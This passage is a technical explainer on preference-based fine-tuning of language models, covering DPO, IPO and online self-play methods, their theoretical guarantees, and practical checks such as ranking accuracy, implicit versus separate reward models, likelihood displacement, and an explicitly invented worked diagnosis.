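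Exploration bonuses also work with an upper limit on the expected value of some quantity, such as harmfulness. Wei, Guo and colleagues give guarantees for this setting in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*. The guarantees don't depend on the coverage of the initial data, and they apply to a DPO-style loss under Bradley–Terry and an IPO-style loss under arbitrary preferences.

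### What exploration costs in computation

XPO needs few labels, but finding the policies it requires may be intractable. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) count labels and sampled responses separately, using the number of sampled responses to measure computation. They study log-linear policies and assume that the learner discovers responses and their features only by sampling.

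Let C be the largest ratio π*/π_ref. For rewards between 0 and 1 and at least β⁻³ features, they construct problems with a single prompt on which every algorithm must either get feedback on at least an eighth of all responses or sample on the order of

min(C, e^(1/(2β)))

responses. The high-reward response in these problems is rare under the reference policy and under nearly every other policy in the class. The learner can find it only by sampling from the reference policy about C times or by searching an exponentially large set of weights. At β = 0.1 the exponential term is only 148, but at β = 0.01 it is 5 × 10²¹. Clever exploration can reduce the number of labels, but it can't replace a base model that already writes good responses now and then.

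Their algorithm SpannerSampling comes close to this limit. It draws many responses from the reference policy but collects feedback only on pairs whose features differ in a direction that earlier pairs cover poorly. It then fits a reward and turns reference samples into samples from an exploratory policy by rejecting some of them. The number of labels doesn't depend on C, but the number of sampled responses grows in proportion to it. The result is a sampling procedure rather than an ordinary set of weights, and producing each answer takes roughly C draws from the reference policy.

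Foster and colleagues also prove that XPO can't avoid this through better optimization. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no algorithm that explores only with policies from the log-linear class can be efficient in both labels and computation, even if its running time is allowed to be exponential in 1/β. This includes every method that gets its exploratory policies by minimizing any loss over the class.

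Much less computation can be enough if π* is log-linear token by token. The computation needed by a variant that explores one token at a time then depends on how much π* raises the probability of any single token, rather than on C. Even if that factor is at most 2, C for a 100-token response can be as high as 2¹⁰⁰.

### Preferences without a score: a game between policies

When no reward fits the preferences, the win rate against a fixed data policy depends on who the opponents are. One way to avoid choosing them is to let the policy compete against other policies that are also trying to win. In the regularized game, two players choose policies π and π′, and the first receives

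P(π ≻ π′) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a rater prefers a response from π to one from π′. The second player's payoff has the roles exchanged, so the two payoffs sum to 1. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing policy alone.

Against a fixed π′, the first player faces the IPO objective with μ = π′, plus a constant. Over all policies, the best reply is therefore proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(p*(y ≻ π′)/β). The game is symmetric, and it has an equilibrium in which both players use the policy that is the best reply to itself:

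π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(p*(y ≻ π)/β).

Online IPO minimizes the IPO loss on pairs sampled from the current policy, without differentiating through the sampling. Calandriello and colleagues show that the method's target is this equilibrium. For a tabular policy, the gradient vanishes only when π minimizes the IPO loss with μ = π, which is the condition in the equation above.

The gradient also has a meaning for a network. In variance form, the IPO loss is 2 · Var_μ[u(y) − q(y)/β], where u is the log-ratio and q the win rate against μ. Its gradient with μ held fixed is 4 · Cov_μ(u − q/β, ∇log π). Now set μ = π. The average of ∇log π over a policy's own responses is zero, so the gradient becomes

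−(4/β) · E[(q(y) − βu(y)) · ∇log π(y)], with y from π.

This is −4/β times the gradient of a player's payoff against a fixed copy of itself. The derivation doesn't assume that response probabilities can vary freely, so each online IPO update improves the network's payoff against its current self, apart from the effects of sampling noise and step size. Training can still stop at weights that no small change would improve, even though a distant policy that the network can represent would beat the current one. The gradient identity also doesn't guarantee that training converges.

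In the earlier example with preferences of 70, 70 and 60 percent, IPO at β = 0.25 favoured B when trained on data that was mostly C. If a tabular policy continues training from there on pairs it generates, A leads after one more round, and the policy settles at (0.48, 0.29, 0.23). This equilibrium does not depend on the initial data, and lowering β would concentrate the policy on A, the majority's favourite.

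Online DPO doesn't solve this game. Under Bradley–Terry preferences, the RLHF optimum is one of online DPO's stationary points. When only two responses are possible, online DPO agrees with online IPO only if raters are indifferent between the two responses.

### Nash-MD and IPO-MD

Nash-MD, an earlier method that Calandriello and colleagues build on, trains the policy against an opponent that is closer to the reference policy than the current policy is. The opponent's policy is proportional to π^(1−m) · π_ref^m, a mixture that equals the current policy at m = 0 and the reference policy at m = 1. Nash-MD updates the policy only on the policy's own response. IPO-MD, which Calandriello and colleagues introduce, draws both responses from the mixture and applies the IPO loss.

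For tabular policies, the two methods have the same fixed point, and the mixture at that point is the equilibrium of the game with β replaced by β/(1 − m). But when m is above zero, Nash-MD averages its gradient over responses from the policy, while IPO-MD averages over responses from the mixture, so a network that can't represent the fixed point may end up with different weights under the two methods. Sampling from the mixture of whole responses isn't feasible, so in practice both methods mix the probabilities one token at a time, which gives a different distribution.

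Calandriello and colleagues compared the online methods on news summarization, using a policy with 770 million weights, a preference model with 3 billion weights as the labeller and PaLM 2 as the judge. Online IPO won 61 percent of comparisons with online DPO, 62 percent with Nash-MD and 79 percent with reinforcement learning on a reward model. It won 51.5 percent against IPO-MD, which is within the noise. They chose the settings of every method except reinforcement learning by its win rate against a fixed reinforcement learning policy, so the 79 percent probably overstates online IPO's advantage over reinforcement learning. Online IPO's advantage over Nash-MD may come from less noisy gradients, since it learns from both responses in a pair.

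### What carries over to a network

| Result | Policy class in the proof | Status for a neural policy |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy DPO converges quickly (Kim and colleagues) | Log-linear, contains π* | Unproved if the features change in training |
| XPO's guarantee (Xie and colleagues) | Any class that contains π*, with bounded implicit rewards | Holds if training finds the global minimum every round |
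| Poor coverage forces heavy sampling (Foster and colleagues) | Log-linear, worst case | A warning, since real tasks may be easier |
| Online IPO follows the gradient of self-play (Calandriello and colleagues) | Any differentiable class | Holds |
| Online IPO's only stationary point is the equilibrium (Calandriello and colleagues) | Tabular | The equilibrium must be in the class, and other stationary points can exist |

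These theorems assume policies that are log-linear in whole responses, whereas training only a network's last layer gives policies that are log-linear in each token. Foster and colleagues show that the second class can fail to contain policies from the first. They name efficient exploration with nonlinear policies as perhaps the most important question they leave open. For general policy classes, Kim and colleagues prove fast convergence for on-policy methods that regress on a reward model's scores, but they assume that the class contains π* and that coverage worsens in a regular way as the policy moves away from π*.

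### Labels, labeller errors and feedback

Each new pair needs a preference label. A full training run by Calandriello and colleagues has 30,000 steps with 32 pairs each, so it needs 960,000 labels. A preference model trained on 92,820 human comparisons supplies them. At this scale the labeller is almost always a model, which can only generalize from existing human comparisons to the policy's current responses.

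On-policy training also moves the policy toward whatever the labeller prefers. Kim and colleagues assume an exact labeller for this reason, and warn that repeated training on one model's labels can lead to overfitting. Suppose the two-response example at β = 0.2 also has a bad response that the reference policy writes once in 10,000 times, and that the labeller overrates, scoring it 2 above the common one. The optimal policy for this labeller writes the bad response 47 percent of the time. A fixed set of 2,000 pairs has a 33 percent chance of containing it, but every new round is another chance to find it. An exploration bonus makes finding it more likely, so a developer who adds one needs a labeller that is reliable on unusual responses.

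Errors can also persist because the policy generates its own training data. In the small batch from the same example, there is a 6 percent chance that the good response wins only one of the four useful pairs. If that happens, DPO lowers the good response's probability from 0.01 to 0.00004. The response then has a 1.6 percent chance of appearing in the next 200 pairs, so the policy is unlikely to get the evidence that would correct the mistake. If one response in each pair came from the reference policy instead, as in XPO, that chance would be 87 percent.

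## Checking a trained model against the assumptions

A developer can at least partly test most of the assumptions behind a preference loss on a fine-tuning run, but can't test any of them with the training loss, which is the easiest number to read.

### Why a falling loss is not enough

The DPO loss on a pair falls whenever the log-probability of the preferred response rises relative to that of the rejected one. As Wills and colleagues point out, this can happen while both responses become less likely. With one label per pair, the loss can also fall because the model memorizes individual labels. If 73 percent of raters agree on each pair, no policy can have a population loss below 0.58, so a training loss of 0.4 means the model has fitted individual raters' labels.

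Nor does a lower loss mean that the policy ranks the pair correctly. Let c = log(π_ref(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)), which is positive when the reference policy favours the rejected response. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* proves that the trained policy gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the other one if and only if the loss on the pair is at most

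−log σ(βc).

At β = 0.1, this threshold is 0.69 for c = 0, 0.31 for c = 10 and 0.007 for c = 50. When c is large enough, even the optimal policy is above the threshold, as in the earlier example of an optimum that misranks a pair.

A 2024 paper measured the ranking accuracy of 16 open models on six datasets. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response the higher probability. On AlpacaFarm, which has several human ratings per pair, four preference-tuned models with 7 billion weights (Zephyr, Tulu 2, Gemma and Llama 2 Chat) scored 40 to 42 percent, or 53 to 54 percent after a correction for length. The paper also estimated the accuracy that perfect optimization would achieve, and the models fell 19 to 59 percentage points short of the median estimates.

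That gap overstates the failure of training. The calculation assumes training on the test pairs and treats unanimous ratings as almost certain preferences. If unanimity counts as 99 percent agreement, then at β = 0.1 the ideal policy multiplies the odds by about 10²⁰, enough to override nearly any reference policy's ranking. Raw ranking accuracy also depends heavily on length. On the HH-RLHF test set, it was 46.0 percent for GPT-2 and 46.5 percent for Zephyr after DPO, although Zephyr is a far better model.

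The paper's training runs, which applied DPO to GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, are more informative. In the Pythia run, fewer than 10 percent of the pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly had flipped when validation loss was lowest. In a further test, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training. Later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising and test loss kept falling, so a developer who watched only the loss would have kept training a model that was getting worse.

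Rankings have changed more in some newer models. In 2025, Gopalan and colleagues found that DPO raised the ranking accuracy of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models a lot when the training and test pairs came from the same benchmark, but much less after training on UltraFeedback. Half of these tests used exam answers, which are probably easier to reorder than long replies. In the 2024 paper, the hardest pairs to flip were much longer than the easy ones. The wide spread in δ_ref that Yang and colleagues reported for Llama-3-8B-Instruct in 2026 suggests that many pairs in general preference data are still hard to flip.

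### Repeated labels on triples of responses

A developer can test whether any score fits the preferences before training, because the test needs only the labels. For a prompt with three responses, the developer can have many raters compare each of the three pairs. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds sum to zero around the triple. In the earlier example with preferences of 70, 70 and 60 percent, the sum is 1.29. Its standard error with n labels per pair is about 3.7/√n, so reducing the standard error to half of 1.29 takes 33 labels per pair, or about 100 in all.

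Ordinary preference datasets cannot support this test. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) measures how far the average outcome on each pair lies from the difference in fitted scores. It proves that this distance is always zero if the compared pairs form a tree, with no closed loops. One pair per prompt is the simplest tree, so some score always fits it. The paper's main results are for graded outcomes, so yes-or-no labels need an adapted version.

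A developer who prefers to cover many prompts can collect only two independent labels on each pair of a triple, which gives two sets of three labels. Under Bradley–Terry, a set is as likely to form the cycle "A over B, B over C, C over A" as the reverse cycle. When both sets form cycles, the two cycles should run in the same direction half the time. In the 70, 70 and 60 percent example, they do so 66 percent of the time. But both sets form cycles in only one triple in 16, so detecting a misfit of this size takes around 600 triples and 3,700 labels.

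Labels can pass the test and still be untrustworthy. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out that Bradley–Terry scores can perfectly represent a systematic preference for concise answers or familiar formats. Labels from inattentive raters with such a preference would pass the test, and the policy would learn the preference.

Repeated labels can also be used to estimate the highest accuracy any model could reach, which Wills and colleagues prove is the average share of raters in the majority. With only a few labels per pair, this estimate will be too high. If raters are evenly split on a pair, for example, three labels will still show a majority of at least two thirds.

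### Held-out accuracy against a separate reward model

One way to look for limits in the policy class is to train a separate reward model from the same starting model on the same pairs, then compare how often it and the policy's implicit reward each agree with held-out labels.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, made this comparison with Gemma models of 2 and 7 billion weights and with Mistral-7B. They trained each model on one of three datasets and tested it on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the two kinds of reward were about equal, with the separate model more accurate in 52 percent of experiments. On the other datasets, the separate model was more accurate in over 90 percent. The implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3 percent on average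 and 7 percent at most.

The difference affected further training. When Lin and colleagues used each reward to label new responses for two more rounds of DPO, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1 to 13.9 percent with the separate model and to 11.1 percent with the implicit reward.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, repeated the comparison on six newer models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 8 billion weights. The average accuracies were:

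| Training data | Test pairs | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | The same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | A different mathematics benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
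| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward did better on mathematics and code after training on chat, so it is not worse everywhere. The two studies' results on held-out chat pairs also conflict, perhaps because of differences in tuning.

Razin and colleagues trace the weakness to individual tokens. If training leaves the network's hidden representations fixed, a training step changes the separate model's reward for a new response according to how similar that response's representation is to those of the two training responses. The change in the implicit reward also depends on which tokens the responses share, and the step can lower the implicit reward of a paraphrase of the preferred response. In a test with statements of agreement and disagreement, both rewards ranked responses perfectly in their original wording. On paraphrases, the separate model still ranked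 them perfectly, but the implicit reward was right only 2 percent of the time.

Another experiment tested whether implicit rewards do worse because the policy has to learn to write good responses as well as recognize them. The task was to recognize a closed route that visits every point of a graph once. The implicit reward was right on 99.3 percent of test pairs and the separate reward model on 98.0 percent, yet the policy never wrote a correct route. An accurate implicit reward is therefore weak evidence that the model writes better responses.

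A gap on held-out pairs could come from a policy class that is too small or from poor generalization. Accuracy on the training pairs helps tell them apart. If the implicit reward is less accurate than the separate model on those pairs too, after enough training, the policy class or the optimizer is a likely cause. If both fit the training pairs equally well, as Lin and colleagues found, the problem is generalization. Even a perfect fit would not prove realizability, because π* must also have the right reward differences on pairs that nobody compared.

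### Probability ratios on the model's own responses

Coverage depends on the responses the trained policy generates, so one can check it by sampling that policy's responses to held-out prompts and computing log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) for each one. The average estimates the KL divergence from the reference policy, but the largest values matter more for coverage.

The DPO derivation supplies a limit to compare them with. At the optimum for a reward r, the implicit reward of a response is r(x, y) − β log Z(x), and β log Z(x) is never less than the reference policy's average reward. Therefore

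β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) ≤ r(x, y) − (average reward of responses from π_ref).

A separate reward model can estimate the limit on how much fine-tuning should raise a response's probability. If it scores a response 0.5 above the average for the reference policy's responses, then at β = 0.1 the optimal policy makes that response at most e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as before. A response whose increase is well above the limit has gained more probability than its reward justifies. For IPO, the win rate against the data policy replaces the reward.

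If the comparisons came from a different model μ whose probabilities are available, the ratio π/μ directly measures how unusual the policy's responses are in the data. If that model is closed, a developer can compute only π/π_ref.

This check can miss problems. A thousand samples have a 10 percent chance of including a response that the policy writes once in 10,000 samples. The reward model may also be wrong about the same unusual responses, so people should read the most extreme ones. The samples come from a single policy, so they cannot establish all-policy coverage.

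### When preferred responses lose probability

The log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses are worth recording separately during training, because the loss can fall while the preferred responses become less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Other responses must then gain probability, possibly ones that no rater compared.

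The mechanism is easiest to see with one-token responses. A language model scores each next token z by the inner product of a hidden vector, which represents the text so far, and a token vector W_z. A DPO step moves the hidden vector in the direction W_w − W_l, where w is the preferred token and l is the rejected one. If we ignore changes to the token vectors, the score of any token z therefore changes in proportion to W_z · (W_w − W_l).

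Suppose the vectors are single numbers, with −1 for "No", −2 for "Never" and 1 for "Yes", and training prefers "No" to "Never". Training then moves the hidden vector in the direction −1 − (−2) = 1, which lowers the score of "No", lowers the score of "Never" twice as fast, and raises the score of "Yes". If the probabilities of "No", "Never" and "Yes" start at 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, moving the hidden vector by 2 changes them to 0.23, 0.006 and 0.77. At β = 1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13, even though the model's most likely answer changes from "No" to "Yes".

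Razin and colleagues found that training a language model on a single prompt can make the preferred response less likely. When "No" was preferred to "Never", the probability of "No" in OLMo-1B fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average, and variants of "Yes" became more likely. When "Sure" was preferred to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" in Llama-3-8B fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" were among the tokens that became more likely.

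For longer responses, they derive a similarity measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H_w and H_l be the sums of the hidden vectors over all positions in the preferred and the rejected response. Then

CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖².

A higher score predicts more displacement. Computing the score takes one pass over the dataset and no training. Razin and colleagues tested the prediction by training models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, with scores ranging from low to high across the sets. Preferred responses lost more log-probability in sets with higher scores. Neither edit distance nor the similarity of the final hidden vectors predicted these drops.

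Their most worrying result is that DPO meant to make models refuse unsafe prompts made them refuse less often. For each prompt, they sampled two responses from the model and preferred refusals to compliance. For more than 70 percent of prompts, both responses were refusals, so a reward model chose the preferred one. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma-2B. Training on only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop. Adding a likelihood term to the loss also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less.

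These pairs came from the reference policy, so drawing the data from the right distribution does not prevent the problem by itself. The models are from 2024, but Razin and colleagues (2025) found a related effect, failures on paraphrases, in newer ones, including Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 models. The one-weight example of Gopalan and colleagues shows that the best response can lose probability even at the exact minimum of the DPO loss, so better optimization will not always fix the problem.

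Displacement can also be harmless, as in the simulation by Song and colleagues, so a developer has to check which responses gained probability. This is easiest when a classifier can sort the responses, as with refusals.

### Refitting with different weights

Retraining is the check that takes the most compute. It involves sorting the pairs into kinds, such as two good responses or one good and one bad, doubling the weight of one kind in the loss, and comparing the new policy with the old one on held-out pairs of every kind. If Bradley–Terry and realizability hold and the data are plentiful, the weights do not change DPO's optimum. Without realizability, they can reverse the ranking of the two best responses, as in the earlier example with three responses and one weight.

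A second run with the original weights and a new random seed shows how much change to expect from chance. A larger change can come from a restricted policy class or from preferences that no score fits, and the triples help separate these causes. The check does not work for IPO, because its optimum depends on the data policy even when every assumption holds.

### A worked diagnosis

The figures in this example are invented. A developer uses DPO with β = 0.1 to train a chat model with 8 billion weights. The training data consists of 60,000 response pairs sampled from the reference policy, with one label per pair. Some of the prompts are unsafe.

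| Check | Invented reading | Assumption it points to | Suggested change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.41 on training pairs, 0.63 on held-out pairs; repeated labels put the lowest possible loss at 0.57 | Each label reflects the wider population of raters | Fewer passes over the data, or more labels per pair |
| Triples | 3 of 40 sums lie more than two standard errors from zero; chance would give about 2 | Bradley–Terry, with no clear violation | None |
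| Accuracy on training pairs | Implicit reward 86%, separate reward model 85% | Realizability, with no sign of violation | None |
| Accuracy on held-out pairs | Implicit reward 62%, separate model 70%, ceiling 74% | The implicit reward generalizes to new responses | Label new responses with the separate model |
| The policy's own responses | 18% exceed the limit on the implicit reward | Coverage | Fresh pairs from the current policy, or a KL penalty on sampled responses |
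| Preferred responses | Average log-probability falls by 14; refusals of unsafe prompts fall from 82% to 61% | Coverage, with harmful displacement | Remove pairs with high CHES scores, especially those with two refusals |
| Refit with double weight on pairs of two good responses | Accuracy on them changes by 1 point, as it does with a new seed | Realizability, with no sign of violation | None |

The policy class and the preference model are unlikely to be the main problem. Switching to IPO is not an obvious remedy, since Razin and colleagues saw displacement with IPO too. The developer should deal with the refusals first, because that failure is the most harmful and the easiest to fix, as filtering the pairs and retraining requires no new labels. The next step is to sample new pairs from the retrained policy and label them with the separate reward model, once people have checked that model's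 scores on the most extreme responses.

Other results would call for different changes. Suppose the implicit reward had reached only 70 percent on the training pairs, and the refit had gained 9 points on pairs of two good responses while losing 6 on the rest. The policy would be improving on one kind of comparison at the expense of another. The developer could train more of the layers, try AuxDPO, or give more weight to the comparisons that matter most in use. If 15 of the 40 triples had failed, a larger network would not help, and the developer would have to either decide whose preferences to follow, for instance by training on separate groups of raters, or use online IPO, whose target does not require a score.
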